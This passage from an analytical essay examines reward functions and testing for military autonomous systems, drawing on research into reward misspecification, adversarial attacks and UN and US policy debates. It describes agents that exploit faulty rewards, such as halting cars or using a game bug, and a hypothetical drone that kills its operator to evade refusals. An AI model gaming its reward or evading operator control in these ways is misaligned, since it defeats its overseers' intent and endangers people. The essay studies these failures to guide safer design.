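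The tests have also become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) objected that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative adversaries. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A parallel set of tests tried stronger safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the user. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. The agents in these tests no longer had the perfect information that the AlphaDogfight simulator had supplied, though intercepting a target is simpler than fighting one.

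Another agent learned to evade missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew it through more than 100 test points, and that at one stage Lockheed's engineers corrected the code and loaded it back into the aircraft within hours. Quick corrections are valuable, but each one produces a slightly different agent, and earlier test results may not hold for it. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight team had found that even the same trained networks gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The difference compounded over fifty decisions a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss.

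### Nine faulty rewards

A dogfight contest can show that an agent exploits whatever the score leaves out, but not how often this happens or which omissions matter. Finding that out requires writing faulty rewards on purpose and comparing the results with a better measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) does this in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin for diabetic patients, and Riverraid, an old video game in which the player flies a warplane up a river.

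For each setting, the researchers wrote a true reward, representing what the designer wanted, and one or more faulty versions. They trained agents on the faulty versions and scored them on the true one. The nine faulty rewards were of three types.

- Misweighting: the reward covers the right aims but gives them the wrong weights. A traffic controller's reward penalises sudden lane changes too little.
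- Wrong ontology: the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the aim. The controller maximises average speed, although the aim is short journeys.
- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter. The controller monitors speed only near a junction.

The invented gun example in the opening section was a case of misweighting, since its penalty for a lost ship was slightly too low. The road sensors in Laos had the wrong scope because they covered only known roads.

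Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger neural networks. Sorted by type, their results were as follows.

| Type of fault | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the clearest example, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Stopping a car can earn a higher reward than letting it merge. With 20 cars, for example, the average speed is 57 miles an hour if 19 travel at 60 and one stands still, but 55 if the last car merges and slows everyone to 55.

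The agents' behaviour changed suddenly once their networks reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, and the behaviour of smaller agents did little to predict it. The faulty reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen steady improvement.

Checking beforehand whether the two rewards usually agree would not have helped much, because in most cases they were strongly correlated, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference. Two rewards can agree on average over the situations agents usually meet, while training leads agents to the few where they differ. The detectors Pan and colleagues tried for spotting such agents were unreliable, and each did little better than chance on at least one task.

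The study's only warplane was in the game Riverraid. In one version, agents were rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. The more capable agents fired less but survived longer, so they got further up the river and scored more. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, and they collected reward for surviving without shooting or flying anywhere.

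The researchers chose the faults, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. One of the five is also debatable, because many patients would call the outcome a success. In this case, which involved diabetes, the supposedly faulty reward was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The larger agents reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, which cost more.

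The table may also make misweighting look safer than it is. In another test on Riverraid, the reward penalised jerky movement too little. Larger networks did no harm, but the true reward rose at first and then fell as training went on.

For weapons, the most important result is that an agent's behaviour can change abruptly as it is scaled up. A developer could test a small or early version thoroughly and find nothing wrong, but the good results may not carry over to a larger agent trained on the same reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar for a different weakness, in a more military setting. Its agents learned to direct a simulated armoured force, and an attacker then made tiny changes to what they observed. The agents performed much worse as a result, and fully trained agents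 seemed to resist the changes less well than partly trained ones. The attack assumed that the enemy had complete access to the agent's network, which would be hard to get in practice.

### Ground or kills

Dabholkar and colleagues also give their rewards in full, and these show how much a single term can change. They built two scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the first, a blue force attacks across a dry riverbed. It gains 10 points for each of its units that crosses and each red unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each of its own units that retreats or is destroyed. In the second, blue defends a base, and the designers dropped the points for crossing and retreating to encourage it to stay put and concentrate on destroying the attackers.

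Here is an invented comparison of two plans at the riverbed, scored both ways.

| Plan | Blue units across | Red destroyed | Blue lost | Score with ground | Score without ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 6 | 2 | 4 | +40 | −20 |
| Stay and shoot | 0 | 4 | 2 | +20 | +20 |

If a headquarters used the first score and its tank units used the second, the headquarters would want the units to cross, but the units would score higher by staying where they were. Neither would be breaking a rule or reporting anything false. Dabholkar and colleagues did not set up such a conflict, because they used the two rewards in separate scenarios, not at different ranks. But a designer could easily create one by taking an agent trained to defend and reusing it in a force whose commander has orders to attack.

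Even the score that includes ground omits part of the mission, which was to cross the riverbed and defeat the defenders so that a larger force could pass through. A unit that crosses earns 10 points whether or not it leaves the route open. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), which describes earlier work with the same scenario, notes that developers could add further terms based on the commander's intent. Someone would then have to set the value of an open route relative to that of a tank.

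Chang, Keblis and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Misinformation and Disinformation*, gave different rewards to different ranks in a mathematical model of a command element with two combat units, each facing a group of militants. The commander's reward depends on the ground taken, while each unit's reward also depends on its own casualties. Each unit can attack the militants in front of it or support the other unit with fire, and each tells the other where it is, with some chance of error.

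One would expect the commander to gain if the units' messages became more accurate. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the chances that a message on each of the two channels is wrong. When both are small, the value of the operation to the commander is approximately

*V* = *V*₀ + *a*₁ε₁ + *a*₂ε₂.

If the commander and the units have the same reward and the units respond to it optimally, neither *a*₁ nor *a*₂ is positive, so errors never help. When the units' reward differed from the commander's, the coefficients were positive in some situations and negative in others. Better communication could then leave the commander worse off. For example, a unit that knows exactly where its neighbour is may find it safer to hang back and give supporting fire than to advance.

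Giving everyone the same reward did not always solve the problem. When the units chose whatever gave the highest immediate reward, better information could again hurt the commander. Chang and colleagues generated 500,000 random examples of such games, some between allies and some between enemies, and the usual expectation about information failed in 10.1 per cent of them. Although that figure does not describe real battles, it shows that the problem extends beyond a few contrived cases and that better radios will not necessarily make up for conflicting objectives.

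### Two stories that were not experiments

The best-known example of a military AI exploiting its reward function is hypothetical. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a drone that had learned in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites for points. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported the story as the result of a test. The colonel then explained that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

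The reasoning behind the story is sound but incomplete. If there are *N* missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on a share *q* of them, the drone gains *qN* points by killing the operator. With 100 sites and *q* = 0.2, that is 20 points, so a penalty of 10 for killing the operator would be too small. But an agent could learn this only in a simulator where it could attack the operator and where the operator's death ended the refusals. The AlphaDogfight simulator contained only two aircraft, so an agent trained there could not have learned to attack its operator or to protect anyone.

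Colijn and Podar's fireworks scenario is also invented, as is their scenario in which a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall because it conflicts with its objective. Such scenarios can suggest what to test, but they provide no evidence of how likely the behaviour is. The evidence that trained agents exploit faulty rewards comes from work such as Pan and colleagues', in which no agent controlled a weapon outside a video game.

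Much less is public about weapons in service. Published accounts of older autonomous weapons, such as the CAPTOR mine, describe rules written by engineers. A weapon that only follows such rules has no training reward to hack, although its rules can still be wrong. For newer systems, manufacturers and armed forces seldom disclose whether any part of the weapon learned from a reward, let alone the reward's terms and weights. Lockheed, unusually, published nearly all of these for its AlphaDogfight entry, but that agent flew only in simulation.

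The lack of confirmed reward hacking in a fielded weapon is weak evidence that it has not happened, because outsiders would need to know the reward to tell hacking from an ordinary malfunction. Recognising it will matter more as learned agents move beyond test aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A flights were helping the Air Force develop its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside human pilots, and that the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade.

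## Writing and testing objectives for an autonomous combat system

Most of the evidence on bad military metrics is about people, many of whom falsified numbers to protect their careers. An autonomous weapon does not have this motive, so anyone applying the lessons of Vietnam or Colombia to reward functions first has to work out which failures depended on human motives.

### Soldiers and software

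Norman Schwarzkopf made up a body count of 250 to get callers off the radio, and Colombian soldiers murdered civilians to earn leave and promotion. Software has no such motives, so this kind of false reporting should be less common with machines. It will still happen, because people design, sell, test and command the weapons. A company that needs the next contract has as much reason to overstate a success rate as a battalion commander had to overstate a body count. Software can also produce false reports without any motive. If its reward depends on its own record of hits, training reinforces whatever adds hits to that record, whether or not the hits were real.

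The problems of wrong measures and enemy deception carry over to machines most directly, because neither depends on career incentives. The analysts who first judged merchant-ship guns by the aircraft they shot down chose the wrong measure honestly, and a decoy can fool a camera as well as a pilot.

An autonomous system can also learn to game its metric, and training explores ways to raise a score far more thoroughly than people do. An officer with a six-month command could try only a few ways to raise his count, and many officers would have refused to try the worst of them, though Colombia shows that people can be ruthless in pursuit of a number. Training can try millions of variations and keep whatever scores best, restrained only by what the designers put into the reward or the system's limits.

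Machines that run the same software also share its mistakes. Suppose each of 100 gun crews has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a medical drone for an attack drone on a given day. If the crews err independently, an average of one will make the mistake, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in ten million. If 100 weapons run identical software, there may instead be a 1 per cent chance that all of them make it. Both cases average one mistake, so both would meet or fail any limit on the average. But developers can correct all 100 weapons with one update, whereas the US Army was still struggling with dishonest reports 45 years after its War College described them.

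Soldiers also usually know what an order is for, unlike an agent that has learned only from a reward. Software built on a large language model may have much of this background knowledge because it has learned from human writing, but it could explain an order's purpose and still not act on it.

Machines have the great advantage that developers can, before use, put them through the same ambush ten thousand times, changing only the weather, to find out how often they attack unlawfully. No army can test a colonel this way. Tests of autonomous weapons also have to make up for the loss of witnesses, since a fleet of identical weapons includes no soldier who might speak out. The US Army first learned of the killings in Speedy Express from a sergeant's letters, and Colombian families recognised their sons among the supposed guerrillas.

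### Three ways to defend a convoy

In this invented example, a learned system defends supply convoys from attack drones. Its designers have three candidate policies and are assumed, for now, to know exactly how each performs on an average convoy. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a friendly or civilian target.

| Policy | Drones intercepted | Supplies that arrive | Expected wrongful engagements |
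|---|---|---|---|
| A: chases every drone in range | 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| B: stays with the lorries and fires at whatever approaches | 4 | 90% | 0.2 |
| C: as B, but fires only if two sensors agree | 3 | 85% | 0.02 |

On average, policy B therefore makes one wrongful attack for every 5 convoys, and policy C makes one for every 50. The best policy depends on how the designers score them.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Choice |
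|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones intercepted | 10 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Supplies that arrive | 60 | 90 | 85 | B |
| Arrivals minus 10 × wrongful engagements | 55 | 88 | 84.8 | B |
| Arrivals minus 100 × wrongful engagements | 10 | 70 | 83 | C |
| Arrivals, with at most 0.05 wrongful engagements | excluded | excluded | 85 | C |

Counting intercepts is a sound measure only if every drone destroyed helps the convoy. Policy A scores highest on it because it goes after drones that were never going to attack. It also leaves the lorries exposed and is the worst of the three policies in every other respect.

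Counting arrivals comes much closer to the commander's aim, but it does not penalize wrongful engagements. Policy B would win by this rule even if it shot down a friendly aircraft on every trip.

The third kind of rule subtracts a penalty, *w*, for each wrongful engagement. Policy C beats policy B when

85 − 0.02*w* > 90 − 0.2*w*,

which means that *w* has to exceed 5/0.18, or about 28. If the convoy carries 100 tonnes, a weight of 28 makes one wrongful engagement as bad as the loss of 28 tonnes. Somebody has to choose that rate, and the software will then apply it to a convoy of blood for a besieged hospital and to a convoy of spare tyres. The law of proportionality has no fixed rate of this kind.

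Designers who set a limit do not have to state a rate, but they must assume that 0.05 is the right limit and that differences below it do not matter. A fourth policy that delivered 86 per cent with 0.049 wrongful engagements would rank above policy C, even though it would deliver only one more tonne in a hundred and cause more than twice as many wrongful engagements.

### How training handles a limit

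Finding the best policy within a limit is called constrained optimisation. Let *S* be the percentage of supplies that arrive and *W* the expected number of wrongful engagements. The designers want the highest *S* for which *W* ≤ 0.05. A common method trains the system on

*S* − λ(*W* − 0.05)

and adjusts λ as training proceeds. With λ at zero, training chooses policy B, which breaks the limit, so the method raises λ. Once λ passes 28, training switches to policy C, which satisfies the limit. The designers have chosen a limit instead of a weight, and the method has found a weight that enforces it. The limit therefore implies a rate of exchange after all, although nobody had to write it down.

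The method can also exploit a loosely worded limit. Suppose that the designers apply the limit to the average over all convoys and let the system vary its policy from one convoy to the next. The best plan is then to use policy B on one convoy in six and policy C on the rest:

*W* = (1/6) × 0.2 + (5/6) × 0.02 = 0.05.

Arrivals rise from 85 to 85.8 per cent. The average satisfies the limit exactly, but every sixth convoy follows a policy with four times the permitted risk, and the people who live along its route get no benefit from the lower average risk of the other five. Some American drone operators similarly treated their casualty cut-off as an allowance. The designers can prevent this by applying the limit to each convoy separately.

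Some limits are also much easier to enforce than others. The program that kept the X-62A test aircraft within its limits could measure how close the aircraft was to each one. No sensor can measure a wrongful engagement at the moment of firing, so a limit on wrongful engagements can only be a limit on an estimate of them. A weapon can, however, count its own shots. If the designers allow it four shots per convoy, it cannot make more than four wrongful engagements per convoy, however bad the estimate was, but a fifth attacking drone may get through.

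The draft in *Rolling text* (2025), from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), relies heavily on limits that a weapon can check. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out autonomously.

### When the estimate is wrong

Now suppose that the designers estimate these figures in a simulator that contains very few civilian drones. Policy B appears to cause 0.04 wrongful engagements per convoy instead of 0.2, so it appears to meet the limit of 0.05, and it beats policy C on arrivals. With a heavy penalty of *w* = 100, policy B appears to score 86 against 83 for policy C, although its true score is 70. The limit and the penalty were both meant to protect civilians, but either one would now lead the designers to choose policy B, which causes ten times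 as many wrongful engagements as policy C.

Chance can produce the same result, especially when training compares many policies. Suppose designers test 1,000 policies on 20 simulated convoys each, and every policy has a true rate of 0.2 wrongful engagements per convoy. A policy passes if it makes no more than one wrongful engagement. If these mistakes occur independently at a steady rate, each policy has about a 9 per cent chance of passing. The test would therefore probably catch a single unsafe policy, but around 92 of the 1,000 would pass by luck.

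Longer tests make it less likely that a policy passes by luck. With 100 simulated convoys and at most five wrongful engagements allowed, fewer than one in 10,000 of these policies would pass. But more runs won't make up for a simulator that leaves out civilian drones, because they will be missing from every run.

Real trials can expose such an omission, but they need to be long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of wrongful engagements is below 0.05 per convoy, testers need about 60 convoys without one. Policy C is well within that limit but has only a 30 per cent chance of passing this test. A trial of 300 convoys that allowed up to eight wrongful engagements would be fairer, because policy C would pass about 85 per cent of the time and a policy above the limit would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. Few armies could afford 300 realistic convoy runs for every new version.

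### The written reward as evidence

One response to an incomplete reward is to have the system treat it as evidence of what the designers wanted, rather than as a complete definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this. In its example, a robot should reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

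The method starts from the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β*V*),

where *V* is how good the resulting behaviour would be in that environment, judged by the true reward, and β expresses how skilled the designer is assumed to be. Bayes's rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward, given the one that the designer wrote.

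Applied to the convoy, the method would work like this. The designers train the system against attack drones only and give it 1 point for each drone it destroys. They may have meant exactly that, or they may have meant 1 point for an attack drone and −50 for a medical one. Both would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence for one over the other. If the system considers them equally likely and meets an unfamiliar drone that may be carrying blood, the expected score for firing is

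0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5.

Holding fire scores zero. The system would still hold fire if it gave the second interpretation a probability of only 5 per cent.

Inverse reward design also has some use against decoys. In another test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer based the reward on one of two sensors that had always agreed during training. When the sensors later disagreed about some places, an agent that took this reward literally went wherever the rewarded sensor indicated a target. The agent that used inverse reward design could not determine which sensor mattered to the designer, so it chose a target on which both agreed.

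These tests took place in a small grid world called Lavaland. In two of its four versions, the designer had not built anything to recognise lava, so the agent had to work from raw sensor features. When it planned cautiously, it avoided the lava and did substantially better than an agent that took the reward literally.

The method would be harder to apply to a weapon. It needs a good description of the training environment, a roughly competent designer, and a list of possible true rewards that includes the right one. Exact calculation is usually impossible because it means working out how the agent would behave under every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

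Caution is also less dangerous in Lavaland than in combat. The robot can take a slightly longer path around the lava, but a convoy that holds fire may lose its lorries. Unlike lava, an enemy can adapt, and one who learns that the system hesitates over unfamiliar drones will make his own look unfamiliar.

### When the commander misunderstands the machine

Inverse reward design assumes that one true reward would be right both in training and in use. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that sometimes no such reward exists. They define a person's expectations of the machine as limits on how often it should be in certain states. For example, it should never be in a state where it has fired on a friendly aircraft. A reward is misspecified if a policy optimal under it can break any of these expectations.

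In one example, an agent faces two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the agent press the switch that leads to the unsafe state.

The example depends on attaching rewards to actions in a set-up where the agent cannot act after reaching an end state. The supervisor can therefore reward the agent only for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would have worked, because the agent knows which switch leads there.

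The same thing could happen with a convoy. The commander might believe that jammed drones land gently, and so reward jamming above shooting, when in fact jammed drones fall on the town beside the road. If the reward covers only the choice between jamming and shooting, every version of it that the commander would approve leads to more jamming. If it covers damage to the town, the system can choose correctly, as long as it can predict where the drones will fall. This is a good reason to reward results rather than tasks where possible, a distinction similar to the one military staffs make between effectiveness and performance. But designers often reward tasks because results are harder to observe.

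Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that their theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design. That seems too strong, because they prove only that no single reward works in some cases, which may be rare. Their own method infers from the written reward what the person might expect, then asks questions to narrow this down until it finds a policy that meets the expectations or recognises that none can. They tested it on standard benchmark problems. A convoy under attack has no time for questions, so a military version would have to ask them before departure, for example whether jammed drones may fall on houses.

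### Testing the finished system

All of these methods can still produce a weapon that scores well on its own metrics but performs badly in use, so the tests matter a great deal. The earlier cases suggest several practices, though nobody has shown that adopting them all would make an armed force's weapons safer.

People who don't rely on the weapon's own sensors should measure its results. In Laos, the same kinds of sensor found the trucks and measured the results of attacks on them, which hid many errors. For the convoy, staff at the depot can weigh what arrives, and a separate team can track every drone on the test range with instruments that the weapon doesn't use. The team should not belong to the contractor or to the office that wants the weapon in service, because both have an interest in a good result, as a brigade did when it reported its own body count.

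Developers should also keep some measures out of training. They might train the convoy system on arrivals and wrongful engagements, and let only the testers measure how many rounds it fires towards houses or how often it leaves the last lorry undefended. Pan and colleagues could tell that some of their larger agents had got worse only because they had a second measure that was not used in training. A system can learn without the acceptance test, so the testers can keep the test secret. But each time developers retrain a system because it failed, they learn something about the test, so the testers need new measures for the final decision.

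Tests should include an opposing team that tries to deceive the system. This team should fly attack drones that resemble civilian models, harmless drones that resemble attackers, and decoys that draw fire away from the real attack. It should get credit for finding failures, and it should get another try after the developers have fixed them. The team should also change its tricks from year to year, because a system that always faces the same ones will learn only those.

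Approval should have an expiry date. Ukraine keeps changing the value it assigns to targets because Russian tactics keep changing, and a weapon's test results can go out of date just as quickly. Policy C might deliver 85 per cent of supplies against propeller drones and far less against jets. Its approval could lapse after three months, or sooner if the enemy introduces a new type of drone. Because approval might run out in the middle of a battle, a commander could have the power to extend it in writing, which would at least leave a record of who accepted the risk.

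Holding fire has to be a real option, both in training and in tests. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching drone is hostile, *L* the share of supplies that a hostile drone would destroy, and *w* the penalty for a wrongful engagement. If a shot always hits, firing is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*w*.

With *L* = 5 and *w* = 28, the system should fire only if *p*, the probability that the drone is hostile, is at least 85 per cent. With *w* = 100, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. But if every drone in the simulator is hostile, *p* is always 1, and the system never learns to hold fire. The tests should therefore include many encounters in which holding fire is correct, along with enough real attacks that a weapon which never fires will fail.

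### What current rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on such weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current in July 2026. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, and sets up a review process for new weapons. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, which comes close to the deceptive conditions described above. The convoy system might be exempt from the senior part of the review, because the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, but it would still have to meet the testing requirements.

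In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the review process into law and add detail. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which could partly make up for the lack of witnesses. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may prove the most useful because they should be more common than wrongful attacks, so testers could detect a change in their rate with fewer trials.

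The draft bill would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. That office comes closest to a separate verifier, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds. The department also wants to buy counter-drone weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a memo from the defence secretary meant to reform their long approval process. Buying faster is reasonable when the enemy's drones change every few months, but it would be easier to justify with more testers.

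The December 2025 UN draft covers many of the same points. Besides limiting targets and area, it would have states test weapons in realistic simulations, make sure that operators can deactivate them in time, and review any modification that significantly affects how they select targets. A weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even through machine learning in the field. But the draft does not mention the reward or any other objective used in training. States would do the testing themselves, and the tests need not include an enemy who cheats. The draft also does not require a new review when the enemy changes.

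In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the experts had deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. Similar language was back by July, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The July draft also called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the experts' progress but was good enough to start negotiations. The Korean news magazine 한겨레21 was less satisfied, and its *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) complained that wording on human control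 and protection had dropped out.

The final definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also creates a problem for testers. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination may change from one attack to the next. A convoy with five sensors, three recognition programs and four guns could form 60 different combinations of one sensor, one program and one gun. Testing one combination gives limited evidence about the other 59. The United States has a definition problem too. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is no agreement on what "autonomous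 weapons" means.

None of the UN text is binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding.

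### Aims that nobody should score

A more basic objection is that some decisions do not belong in any score, however well designed. The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people supports this view, although it does not discuss reward functions. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

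A designer could penalise an autonomous weapon for shooting someone who is surrendering, but a large enough military gain would outweigh any finite penalty, and the law does not allow that trade-off. An absolute limit removes the trade-off but works only if the software recognises surrender, and a man dropping his rifle in tall grass may look much like one taking cover. A ban on human targets would not depend on recognising surrender. Inspectors could also check part of it by examining what the weapon is designed to attack, without estimating the rate of a rare error from hundreds of trials.

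The trade-off between supplies and lives exists even if nobody writes down a weight for it. A commander who sends a convoy through a town with human gunners also accepts some risk to the people who live there, and CNA's evidence from Afghanistan shows how often soldiers misidentify their targets. People can criticize a written weight before anyone gets hurt, but it fixes the answer for thousands of engagements before anybody knows their circumstances. A commander decides about one convoy and can be asked to explain the decision. It seems reasonable to train a system on the supplies it delivers and to use wrongful engagements to decide whether it is fit for service, but not to let it learn how many supplies make up for a lost life.

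States at war may reject even a narrow ban. Some Ukrainian units are experimenting with software that can decide when to fire, and Ukraine is unlikely to give up such weapons while Russia keeps attacking with infantry.

The convoy system targets drones rather than people, so the ban would not affect it. But the ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers for a day. Many attack drones are ordinary commercial models, which a farmer may also own, with a grenade attached. Under the ICRC's rule, the system could probably fire on its own at a purpose-built attack drone, but a person would have to decide whether to fire at a converted commercial one.
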